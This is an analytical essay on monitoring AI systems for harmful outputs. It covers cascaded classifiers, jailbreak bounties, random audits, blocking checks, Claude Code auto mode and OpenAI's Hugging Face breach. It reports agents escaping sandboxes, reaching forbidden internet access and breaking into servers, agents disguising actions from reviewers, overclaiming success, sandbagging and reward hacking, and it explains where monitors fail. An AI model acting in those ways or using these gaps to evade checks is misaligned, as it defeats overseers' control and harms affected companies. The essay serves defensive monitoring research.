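The exchange classifier and the first cascade have almost identical rates of weaknesses per attempt, but these rates rest on only two weaknesses in the exchange classifier and five in the cascade, too few to show whether adding a cheap first stage reduces security. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the cascade's rate to the exchange classifier's runs from about a sixth to ten. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the attempts as independent, while one tester may send thousands of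 variations on the same idea.

The probe cascade has the lowest rate, but its lead is just as uncertain. If it and the first cascade were equally secure, the probe cascade would have had at most one of their six combined weaknesses about half the time. The evidence is stronger that the three newer systems are more secure than the oldest. Together they had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts. If all four were equally secure, the oldest would have had 13 or more of the 21 weaknesses only about 4% of the time.

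The testers needed 33 hours on average to find a weakness in the first cascade, less than they needed for the exchange classifier. The only weakness they found in the probe cascade, however, took 30 hours, longer than the fastest discovery in any of the other systems. No tester in the paid programme found an attack on either cascade that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did find such an attack on the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

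The comparison also changes too many things at once to isolate the effect of a first stage. For the cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave the testers sample questions and the grading criteria. It also built the second stage on a newer model than the exchange classifier used. The better second stage could have made up for attacks the first stage missed. To find out, Anthropic would have had to let testers attack the newer classifier on its own.

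### Comparing a cascade with a judge at the same cost

Supporters of cascades can reply that attackers can learn to defeat any fixed monitor, including a strong judge that reads everything. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives good evidence for this. The institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. However, its experts took 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier.

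Developers can also repair a monitor after an attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's new classifier blocks a jailbreak that had worked on Claude Fable 5 in over 99% of cases. Developers could repair a probe or a judge in the same way.

The reply is correct, but a strict cascade is still easier to get past than the judge alone, because an attacker has to fool only one of its two monitors. In the running example, 46% of harmful outputs get past the cascade and 10% get past the judge alone. If each new attempt had those odds, an attacker would need about two attempts on average to beat the cascade and ten to beat the judge. The attacker would trigger about one flag before beating the cascade and nine before beating the judge, so the cascade would give the developer much less reason to suspect the account.

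This calculation does not account for real attackers learning from failure. That omission may matter less than it seems, at least for automated attacks. Kramár and colleagues found that a language model did better by starting over each time than by revising its earlier attempts.

The comparison so far favours the judge because it ignores price. In the example, the judge costs 1 unit per output and the cascade costs 0.02. A developer who spent the cascade's budget on a single monitor for every output could afford only one that costs a fiftieth as much as the judge. That monitor would need a recall above 54% to catch more ordinary harm than the cascade. Nobody has measured whether the cascade or the single monitor would be easier to attack deliberately.

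An experiment could settle this by having testers attack both designs at the same computing cost:

- One group attacks a cascade and another attacks a single monitor that reads everything, with both systems guarding the same model and refusing the same share of ordinary requests.
- A third group attacks the cascade's judge running on all traffic. This costs more, but it shows how much security the first stage gives up.
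- The researchers assign testers to the groups at random, tell them how their system works, and offer everyone the same questions and rewards.

A natural way to measure a monitor's strength is by how much time or money an attacker has to spend to get past it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, uses this approach to compare four companies' models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break. The companies' safeguards differ in many ways, so the results don't show whether cascades are weaker than single monitors, but the same method could be used to test that.

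Counting only serious weaknesses would require a very large experiment. If one design had 8.8 per million attempts and the other twice as many, the researchers would need about 2.6 million attempts on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting smaller successes too, such as a detailed answer to a single question, would give them more events to compare.

A developer could learn much sooner where its cascade fails by running the judge on the attacks that have already beaten the cascade. If the judge flags most of them, the first stage is the main weakness. Anthropic's testers found six serious weaknesses in its two cascades, but the published results don't separate those the first stage missed from those the second stage missed.

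## Whether random checks can find what the cheap monitor missed

The records of a cascade don't show how much harm its cheap monitor missed, because the judge never read the outputs the monitor didn't flag. If the developer in the running example calculated the monitor's recall from the 54 confirmed cases alone, the result would be 100%, since the judge could confirm only cases the monitor had flagged. Medical researchers call this verification bias. It makes a screening test look better than it is when only people who test positive go on to have the definitive test.

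A developer can avoid this bias by also giving the judge a random sample of the outputs that the cheap monitor didn't flag. But harm is so rare among those outputs that judging a large enough sample may cost more than running the cascade.

### What a 5% audit finds

The cheap monitor passes 989,941 of the million outputs, and 40 of those are harmful. Auditing a random 5% of the passed outputs costs about 49,500 units, more than twice the cost of the whole cascade. On average, the sample contains two of the 40 harmful outputs, and the judge detects about 1.8. In roughly one in six such audits, the judge detects none.

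That is about 27,500 units per catch, as poor a rate as judging every unflagged output. The developer could catch far more by spending the money on suspicious outputs. In an earlier version of the example, lowering the cheap monitor's threshold raised its recall from 60% to 90% and the share of harmless outputs it flagged from 1% to 10%. The roughly 90,000 outputs just below the original threshold must therefore contain 30 of the 40 missed cases. With 49,500 units, the judge could read 55% of those outputs and catch about 15 cases.

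The audit mainly estimates how many cases the monitor misses. Each missed case has a 5% chance of being selected, and the judge recognises 90% of those selected, so the audit has a 4.5% chance of finding any given missed case. If it finds two, the best estimate is 2/0.045, or about 44 missed cases. The 95% interval runs from roughly 5 to 160, so the monitor's recall could be from 27% to 92%.

This range is very wide, but two findings still make 400 missed cases very unlikely. If the audit had found nothing, the rule of three would have put the number of missed cases below about 67.

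### How much each finding counts

To combine the audit with the cascade's own catches, a developer has to weight each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this method in 1952. If output i had a chance πᵢ of going to the judge, and the judge's recall is R, the estimated number of harmful outputs is

(1/R) × Σ 1/πᵢ

where the sum covers every case that the judge flagged and a person confirmed. The judge reads everything the cheap monitor flags, so each of those cases counts once. It reads one in 20 of the rest, so each case from the audit counts 20 times. With two findings in the audit, the estimate is (54 + 2 × 20)/0.9, or 104 harmful outputs. With one finding it would be 82, and with three it would be 127.

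The developer can sample different kinds of output at any rates it likes, as long as it records the rates and sets none of them to zero, because weighting can't correct for a kind of output that had no chance of being selected.

A cascade with an audit is an example of two-phase sampling, which Neyman described in 1938 for surveys of people. The surveyor first collects cheap information, such as age and address, from a large group, then uses it to decide who gets a long interview. In the cascade, the cheap monitor's score is the first phase and the judge's verdict is the second.

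The first phase catches more harmful outputs and also makes the estimate more precise. The cascade and its 5% audit together cost about 69,600 units and catch about 56 harmful outputs, and the typical error in the estimated total is 29. (This is the standard deviation, and about seven in ten estimates fall within that distance of the true total.) For the same cost, a random sample of all traffic would catch about six harmful outputs, with a typical error of 39.

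### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

Missed cases are more common just below the monitor's flagging threshold than far below it, so sampling both ranges at the same rate seems wasteful. In stratified sampling, the developer divides the unflagged outputs into groups by score, samples each group separately and adds up the estimates of missed cases.

Neyman worked out in 1934 how to divide a fixed number of checks between groups to get the most precise total. The number of checks in each group should be proportional to

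N√(p(1 − p))

where N is the group's size and p is its share of harmful outputs. When harm is rare, this means that the sampling rate should rise with the square root of p. If harm is 100 times more common in one group than in another, the developer should sample it ten times as heavily. If checks in one group cost four times as much, perhaps because its trajectories are longer, the developer should sample that group half as heavily as it otherwise would.

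This differs from the earlier rule for catching harm, which puts the most suspicious outputs first. A developer that wants to know the total has to reserve some checks for outputs that look safe, because there are so many of them.

In the running example, about one output in 3,000 is harmful in the group near the threshold, and one in 90,000 in the rest. The first rate is 30 times the second, so under Neyman's rule the developer samples the first group about 5.5 times as heavily. The table compares three ways to allocate the same 49,500 checks. The last column shows the results if the developer has misjudged where the harm is and only 10 of the 40 missed cases are near the threshold.

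| Plan | Sampled near the threshold | Sampled from the rest | Missed cases found | Typical error | Typical error if only 10 cases are near the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same rate everywhere | 5% | 5% | 1.8 | 29 | 29 |
| Neyman's rule | 19.5% | 3.6% | 5.6 | 21 | 31 |
| Mostly near the threshold | 50% | 0.5% | 13.5 | 47 | 82 |

With Neyman's rule, most estimates fall between 19 and 61, instead of 11 and 69. The developer would need about 91,000 checks to be that precise while sampling everything at the same rate. The audit also finds three times as many of the missed cases.

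The third plan catches the most cases, but it is the worst for estimating how many the monitor missed. If 30 of the 40 missed cases have low scores, the audit has an 87% chance of finding none of those 30. The estimate would then be about 10, and the developer would think its monitor was excellent. If the audit did find one of the 30, that case alone would add more than 220 to the estimate.

An audit concentrated just below the monitor's threshold would mostly overlook people who have found a way to fool the monitor, because their outputs may score very low. It would mainly measure ordinary, slightly ambiguous harm, which more often scores just below the threshold. Neyman's rule is much safer. Even when the developer is wrong about where the harm is, the typical error is only slightly larger than with equal sampling.

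A developer can't know the share of harmful outputs in each group before it has audited some of them. It could start by auditing every group at the same rate and then adjust the rates based on what it finds, while keeping a minimum rate for the outputs with the lowest scores.

### How large the audit should be

To get a good estimate of how much it misses, the developer can combine many days of audits. Ten days of 5% audits would produce about 18 findings, which would put the average between 24 and 63 missed cases a day. One hundred days of 0.5% audits would be just as precise for the same total cost. The 0.5% audit costs about 4,950 units a day, a quarter of the cascade's cost.

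The smaller audit also takes much less human time. The judge wrongly flags one harmless output in a thousand, so a 5% audit produces about 51 flags a day, which take people more than four hours to read at five minutes each. A 0.5% audit produces about five a day.

A smaller audit takes longer to reveal that something has gone wrong. Suppose a new jailbreak spreads and the number of cases the cheap monitor misses rises from 40 a day to 400. The number of outputs it flags might hardly change, but a 5% audit would find about 18 missed cases a day instead of two. If the developer treated six or more findings in a day as an alarm, it would almost certainly notice the change on the first day, with a false alarm about once every three months.

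A 0.5% audit with an alarm at two findings costs a tenth as much as the larger audit and would give the developer a 54% chance of noticing the problem on the first day and a 90% chance by the third. For a service of the size in the example, a small permanent audit therefore seems better than a large one, unless two extra days of harm would be very serious.

Audits are far more informative when the misbehaviour is common. The research lab Transluce looked for coding agents that claimed more success than they had achieved, or that weakened the monitoring or review of their work without the user's permission. A language-model judge read about 8,600 real sessions (Zhang, 2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*). The researchers wrote detailed rules for each problem and tried especially hard to avoid false positives in severe cases, such as an agent that put unreviewed code straight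 into a live product.

The judge found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 95 of 4,990 sessions from a public collection, or 1.9% (95% interval 1.5% to 2.3%). Suppose a company had 100,000 such sessions and its cheap monitor missed 40% of the severe cases, or 760. A 5% audit would find about 34 of these, and the company could then estimate that the monitor had missed between about 520 and 1,060 cases in total.

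Transluce's own sessions were very different, with the judge finding severe cases of either problem in at most 0.1% of them. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. The same applies to monitors, so a developer that measures a monitor's miss rate on one product can't assume the rate is the same on another.

### Harm that the judge misses too

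An audit can find only the harm its judge recognises. The calculation above assumes the judge catches 90% of what the cheap monitor missed, but the two may tend to miss the same cases. With the correlation of 0.28 from the earlier table of overlapping misses, the judge would recognise only 32 of the 40 missed cases, and the audit's average estimate would be 36. If the cheap monitor missed everything the judge misses, the average would be 33. These errors are small compared with a range of 5 to 160, so overlapping misses aren't a strong reason to avoid a small audit.

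A bad judge is a much bigger problem. If its recall were 20%, two findings in a 5% audit would imply about 200 missed cases. Recall can also depend on the type of misconduct. In Hall and Thompson's tests, the best AI auditors caught nearly all reward hacking but about 80% of sandbagging. A developer that uses one recall figure for everything will therefore underestimate the misconduct its judge is worst at recognising.

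### A second cheap monitor as an alternative

The developer could run a second cheap monitor on every output for less money than the 5% audit. Suppose it costs the same as the first, has 50% recall and the same false positive rate, and makes mistakes independently of the first. Running it and having the judge read its new flags costs about 19,900 units. It flags 20 of the 40 missed cases, and the judge confirms 18 of them, ten times as many as the audit finds.

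The overlap between the monitors can also be used to estimate how many cases both miss. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, then catch more and see what share of the second catch is marked. In the example, the judge confirms 54 cases from the first monitor and 45 from the second, with 27 in both groups. The estimated total is 54 × 45/27, or 90, the same number the judge would confirm if it read everything.

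The estimate is right only if the monitors' misses are independent. If the monitors tended to catch the same easy cases and had 36 in common, the estimate would fall to about 68. The developer would then underestimate the problem because its monitors had the same weaknesses. A random audit doesn't depend on how the two cheap monitors' mistakes are related.

Anthropic's self-assessment works partly as a second monitor of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has also helped the company improve its other classifiers. Each missed case can be used to train the monitor that missed it. An audit's few findings can be valuable for the same reason, particularly if one reveals a jailbreak that many people are using.

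### OpenAI's random 5%

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October 2026 combines a cascade with a random audit. Activation probes first score the activity of the company's internal agents. A model-based reviewer then reads everything the probes flag, plus a random 5% of what they don't. Suspicious cases move up through the other layers listed earlier, the last of which is human review.

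An incident that the probes miss therefore has a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. After 59 such incidents, OpenAI would have a 95% chance of having sampled at least one. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic used for some of its internal traffic, reaching the same chance would take about 1,500 incidents. Neither rate is likely to catch a single disastrous act, but the 5% rate is much more likely to reveal a recurring problem early.

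The random sample can make up most of what the reviewer reads. If OpenAI's probes flagged 1% of activity, as in the running example, about 83% of the reviewer's reading would come from the sample. If they flagged 10%, the share would fall to 31%. A developer that finds this too expensive could use a cheaper reviewer for the sample, but would learn less from each check.

Random checks are more likely to catch a scheme that consists of several suspicious actions. If there are ten, and the system samples actions independently, the reviewer has a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Some schemes look suspicious only as a whole, which is a reason for any random audit of agents to sample entire trajectories.

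OpenAI evaluates this system in three ways: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat it. Only the audits can reveal misconduct that nobody has noticed or thought to simulate.

Random audits also make monitoring more useful for measuring a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of internal deployment as one way the company does this. If a new model sets off fewer probe flags than the old one, it may be behaving better, or the probes may be missing more of its misconduct. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity can help distinguish the two, provided the reviewer can still recognise the misconduct.

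### Using a classifier to choose what to label

A developer that wants to study rare harm needs many more examples than random sampling finds. To find them, OpenAI uses LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively). OpenAI says in *Meet LASER* that the method combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find the most valuable data for evaluating a model's safety.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A logistic classifier turns such a list into a probability with the same simple formula as the linear probe described earlier, so it can score millions of conversations cheaply. "Recursively" suggests a loop, which in general would work like this:

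1. The reasoning model labels a first batch of conversations.
2. The developer trains the classifier on those labels and scores the full collection.
3. The reasoning model labels a new batch, chosen with the help of the scores.
4. The developer retrains the classifier on the larger set of labels and repeats the process.

Suppose a classifier trained this way ranked the unflagged outputs in the running example and put half of the 40 missed cases in the top 1%. The judge would need about 550 checks to find each missed case there, compared with 27,500 in a random sample. This fiftyfold reduction would help a developer looking for examples to train or test a monitor on.

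However, the loop needs some examples to start from, and it tends to find more of the same kind. If the first batch contained only weapons requests framed as stories, the classifier might never lead the judge to requests hidden in computer code. Harmful outputs would also make up a far larger share of the labelled set than of ordinary traffic. To estimate prevalence from such a search, the developer would have to give every conversation some known chance of selection and weight the findings accordingly, as Pinterest does when it samples posts that its classifiers rate as risky. A simpler plan is to use the search to find examples and a separate random sample to estimate prevalence.

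### What outsiders can verify

Almost everything above depends on records that only the developer has. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined what companies publish about monitoring their internal agents after the fact. As far as its researchers know, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge how well either system works from what the two companies have published.

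Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts made to contain harmful actions that a misaligned AI might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many get through the later filters and reach a person. That number could be much lower. If the first monitor flagged 95% of attacks and a later filter discarded a third of those, people would see only 63% of the attacks.

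OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of the monitor's reliability if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The verification problem applies here too, because nobody has checked the transcripts that neither the employees nor the monitor flagged.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

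- Report the share of model outputs that they monitor in each type of deployment.
- Report the share of synthetic attacks that the system sends to human reviewers.
- Report the share of those attacks that the reviewers escalate.
- Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
- Make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

An outsider could multiply the first three figures. If a company monitored 90% of outputs, sent 80% of attacks in that traffic to reviewers, and the reviewers escalated 90% of those, it would act on about 65% of attacks. That figure would be much more useful than one monitor's recall, though it would still depend on how realistic the attacks were.

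Random audit results would be a good addition to GovAI's list. If a company published its sampling rate, the number of confirmed findings and its judge's recall, anyone could estimate how many incidents its first monitor had missed.

Coverage figures can also mislead, because an output that only a probe has checked counts as covered. A company with the running example's cascade and a 5% audit could truthfully report 100% coverage, although its strong judge checked only 6% of outputs. Reporting coverage separately for each layer would be clearer.

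*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate by METR and Redwood Research that, before OpenAI expanded its monitoring in July 2026, 75–94% of agent traffic from its strongest models and 99.2% of traffic from its internal Codex coding agents was eligible for monitoring.

Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and test such figures directly. It has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Apollo's proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), lists six claims for evaluators to test. The first is that monitors run everywhere the company deploys AI internally. Another is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an AI runs inside the company but outside its developers' control.

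A small random sample can test the coverage claim well, if the evaluators have a list of agent runs that doesn't come from the monitoring system. They could draw 300 runs at random from the company's computing bills and look for each one in the monitor's records. If all 300 appeared there, the rule of three would put the share of unmonitored runs below 1%. A rogue agent that had hidden its use of the company's computers might not appear in the bills either, so the evaluators would also have to compare the bills with what the machines had been doing.

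## Whether harm can wait for a later check

Random audits find harm after it happens, which is often soon enough. If a coding agent overwrites a backed-up file, someone can restore it the next day. If a customer uses a chatbot to write thousands of scam emails, the developer can close the account before the customer writes thousands more. But nobody can take back a working recipe for a nerve agent once a user has it.

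Only a blocking check, which finishes before the output or action takes effect, can prevent a single irreversible act. It has to cover every action that could do lasting damage, because any action it skips goes ahead. An after-the-fact check of the record can use slower monitors and cover only a sample.

### How soon a sample catches a repeat offender

If a strong judge checks a random 1% of outputs and flags 90% of the harmful ones it checks, it has a 0.9% chance of catching any particular harmful output. The chance that it catches an account at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.009)ᵏ if the account produces k harmful outputs.

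| Harmful outputs from one account | Chance of catching it, 1% sampled | Chance of catching it, 5% sampled |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 37% |
| 100 | 60% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% |

With a 1% sample, an offender would get about 110 harmful outputs on average before a check caught one, which may be tolerable for scam emails.

The formula assumes that the judge has an independent 90% chance of detecting each harmful output it checks. Suppose it instead detects all of them from nine offenders in ten and none from the tenth, perhaps because the tenth writes in a code it can't read. The chance of catching a random offender is then 57% after 100 outputs and never rises above 90%.

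Offenders can also spread their requests across accounts. Someone who makes 500 harmful requests from 50 accounts, ten from each, would lose only about four of the accounts.

A business is more likely to be wrongly flagged as the judge reads more of its outputs. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless outputs it reads. If a business has 10,000 harmless outputs and the judge reads a 1% sample, the business has about a 10% chance of getting at least one flag. A person should therefore confirm a flag before the developer closes an account.

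### Whether the risk of a ban deters anyone

Sampling may also deter people from seeking harmful outputs. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that rational offenders compare their gain from a crime with the chance of punishment multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose a harmful output is worth b to a user, the developer catches it with probability d, and the user values the account they would lose at P. The user expects to gain only if b is greater than dP.

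Suppose a user gains $1 from each harmful output and would have to spend $200 to replace a banned account. With a 0.9% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $1.80, which is more than the gain. If a new account costs $20, the expected penalty is only 18 cents, so the user still profits. To deter the offence, the developer would have to sample about 5.6% of outputs or make new accounts harder to get, for example by verifying users' identities.

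Becker pointed out that heavy penalties can save money on detection. AI developers can do this only to a limited extent because a ban is usually the harshest penalty they can impose on a customer, short of going to the police.

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, when they were working out how to verify arms-control agreements. In an inspection game, an inspector decides how often to check and the other side decides how often to cheat. The other side gains by cheating if the inspector never checks, but if the inspector always checks, nobody cheats and the checks are wasted. The inspector therefore settles on checking some of the time, and the other side on cheating some of the time.

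With the $200 account, users do equally well by cheating or behaving when the developer samples 0.56% of outputs. The developer does equally well by checking or not checking when the average check prevents harm equal to its cost. If a check costs a cent and catching an offender prevents $50 of further harm, that point comes when one output in 4,500 is harmful. A harsher penalty lets the developer check less but doesn't change how much cheating there is. The developer can prevent cheating by committing to a rate slightly above 0.56% and keeping to it even when it finds nothing, because users who believe the commitment have no reason to cheat.

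The threat of a ban after a later check can deter account holders who would mind losing access, but not someone with a supply of stolen accounts or someone who needs only one answer and values it far more than any account. An AI agent has no account to lose, and if it expects someone to read its transcript, it may just disguise what it does, as some of the agents in METR's investigation did.

### How delay limits the choice of monitor

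A monitor that checks work after the fact can be slow. According to AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*, in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents rated the severity of each session within 30 minutes of its completion. OpenAI's long-term aim was to check actions before they run.

A blocking check has to be much faster than one that runs later. If an agent takes 200 actions to finish a task and a judge takes five seconds to check each one, the checks add about 17 minutes. If a filter that takes 0.3 seconds screens every action and sends 17 of them to the judge, the delay falls to under two and a half minutes. The cascade cost formula also works for delay, with seconds replacing units of cost.

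A blocking check also uses less information than a later review of the full record, because it runs before the agent's next actions.

### The two stages of Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic replacement that checks risky actions before they run.

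In auto mode, Claude can read and search files without a check because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the user's project unchecked, since people can review those edits later through version control, which keeps a history of changes. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model rereads the material and reasons in writing before making the final decision. The system stores most of the work from the first reading, which lowers the cost of the second.

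In both stages, the classifier sees only the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict. It also removes the results of Claude's actions, such as the text of web pages, because they might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

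| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One-word verdict alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The written reasoning removes about 95% of the false flags, but it also clears about 11% of the unauthorised actions that the one-word verdict had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's history. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

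For the most destructive commands, a developer might do better to act on the one-word verdict alone and accept more interruptions. In a related step, Anthropic has since added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the classifier is designed never to approve.

Even a 0.4% false positive rate would be a nuisance if each false flag ended the session, because 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of producing at least one false flag. Auto mode instead notifies Claude that the action was blocked and prompts it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops Claude and escalates to the user. A false flag therefore usually leads to one retry.

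Blocking is most clearly useful for actions like the deletion of cluster jobs described earlier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case. Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, or groups of running programs, and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

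People can be much worse than an automated check at stopping dangerous commands. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own code, so they may have cared less than real users would. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

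### Stopping a conversation partway through

A monitor can also follow a conversation as it unfolds and stop it when something looks wrong, but each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps at random, it will interrupt about 3% of harmless conversations with 30 steps. The developer therefore needs to set the threshold based on the false alarm rate per conversation.

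Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a simple way to do this. After each step, a separate model scores how safe the conversation looks so far, and the alarm goes off the first time the score falls below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers try it on n harmless conversations and take the highest value that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × (share wrongly flagged) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

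where ε is the false alarm rate the developer will accept. The added 1/(n + 1) allows for the chance that the n conversations were unusually easy. With 99 conversations and a limit of 20%, the threshold can wrongly flag at most 19. For a limit of 0.1%, the developer would need at least 999 harmless conversations and a threshold that flagged none of them if it had only that many.

The researchers compared this alarm with e-valuator, a more complicated method that uses the whole history of scores. One test used conversations in which people tried to get harmful replies from a chatbot. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, the simple alarm caught 32% of the harmful conversations and e-valuator caught 54%. But the simple alarm went off earlier, after 26% of the conversation on average, compared with 55% for e-valuator.

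If harm builds up evenly through a conversation, the simple alarm and e-valuator prevent almost the same amount. The simple alarm stops 32% of harmful conversations with 74% of their length still to come, and e-valuator stops 54% with 45% to come, so each prevents about 24% of the harm. If the worst reply comes at the end, e-valuator is clearly better. It is also better for finding accounts to ban, where a few minutes' delay hardly matters.

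The averages may exaggerate the difference in speed, because each covers only the conversations that the method caught. E-valuator could have caught the simple alarm's 32% just as quickly, and the other 22% near the end. A test on mathematical reasoning allows a fairer comparison, because both methods caught about 80% of a weak model's wrong solutions. The simple alarm caught them after 35% of the reasoning and e-valuator after 40%.

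The choice of scoring model made more difference than the choice of alarm method. On another collection of harmful text, both methods caught over 99% of harmful outputs within about the first 14% of the text, using a scoring model trained for that task. For mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the scoring model with the monitored model's own confidence in each word, which is free to obtain, and the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about half.

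Those results allow false alarm rates of 20–30%, which is far too high for a service where harm is rare. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites a test on four sets of agent tasks in which monitors that were good at ranking runs still didn't give useful early alerts at low false alarm rates.

### Rerunning the Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 developed over weeks, and OpenAI had several chances to stop it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

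- **May 26:** Agents in training get onto the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplies them with software. Around this time, an internal team notices an agent with forbidden internet access.
- **June 27:** A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents in a hacking test. They decide that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **July 5:** After agents overload Artifactory, OpenAI takes it offline to repair it. Tests resume two days later.
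- **July 8:** Agents get back onto the internet by another route.
- **July 11–13:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **July 19:** Another alert leads OpenAI to discover what has happened.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

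OpenAI wasn't running its monitors of written reasoning on these tests. When it later reran the incident through its current monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they compromised Hugging Face.

With that much warning, an after-the-fact check could have prevented most of the harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that staff must now pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In this case, the alert and the pause together would have taken about an hour.

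The rerun probably overstates the system's performance somewhat, because OpenAI had used its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. The timing also depends on reading the record while the agents are still working. If an agent works for days, a review that starts when its session ends could come days too late.

A random sample would probably have revealed the breach, but not quickly. If OpenAI had judged 1% of the transcripts with 90% recall, it would almost certainly have caught at least one of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, but on average it would have missed about 110 of them before it caught the first one.

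An alert also has to lead to a stop, and on June 27 it didn't. OpenAI had a different problem in September, when a model in training found another way onto the internet. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, a delay that better detection would not have shortened.

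A blocking check might have stopped the Hugging Face attack even earlier. OpenAI ran auto-review, its automatic check on agents' actions, on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones.

### Giving more weight to severe harm

The calculations so far have counted every harmful output equally, but an agent that wipes a customer database does more harm than one that overwrites a scratch file. When Anthropic studied flagged Claude Code sessions, it graded harm from 0, for a local action that the user can fully reverse, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

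Suppose the million outputs in the running example are agents' actions, and 10,000 of them are irreversible, such as deleting live data. Ten of those 10,000 are harmful, as are 90 of the other 990,000. A reversible harm counts as one point and an irreversible harm as 1,000. The table compares three ways to use the cascade's budget of about 20,060 units, assuming for now that every catch comes in time.

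| Plan | Reversible harms caught | Irreversible harms caught | Total caught | Points of harm prevented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong judge on a random 2% | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 182 |
| Cascade on everything | 48.6 | 5.4 | 54 | 5,449 |
| Strong judge on all irreversible actions, cascade on about half the rest | 24.6 | 9 | 34 | 9,025 |

Judging every irreversible action takes about half the budget. Total catches fall by more than a third, but this plan prevents 66% more harm. The plan beats the cascade whenever an irreversible harm is at least seven times as bad as a reversible one, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate of severity.

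The earlier rule for what to judge first divided the probability of harm by the cost of the check. To account for severity, the developer also multiplies by how bad the harm would be. In this example, an irreversible action that the cheap monitor passed has about a one in 2,500 chance of being harmful, while a reversible action that it flagged has about a one in 180 chance. Checking the irreversible action is still about 75 times more valuable.

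The developer should also count only the harm that a catch can still prevent. If the cascade ran overnight, its 5.4 catches of irreversible harm would come too late, and the harm it prevented would fall from 5,449 points to at most 49. Under the third plan, the strong judge can block irreversible actions while the cascade reads the others later, so only 1% of actions have to wait for the judge.

Checking some actions later depends on correctly identifying which ones can wait. Auto mode allows edits inside a project because people can reverse them, but an edit that adds a backdoor could do lasting damage if the company ships the code before anyone reviews it. A developer could let edits through as the agent makes them and require a strong check before the code goes live.
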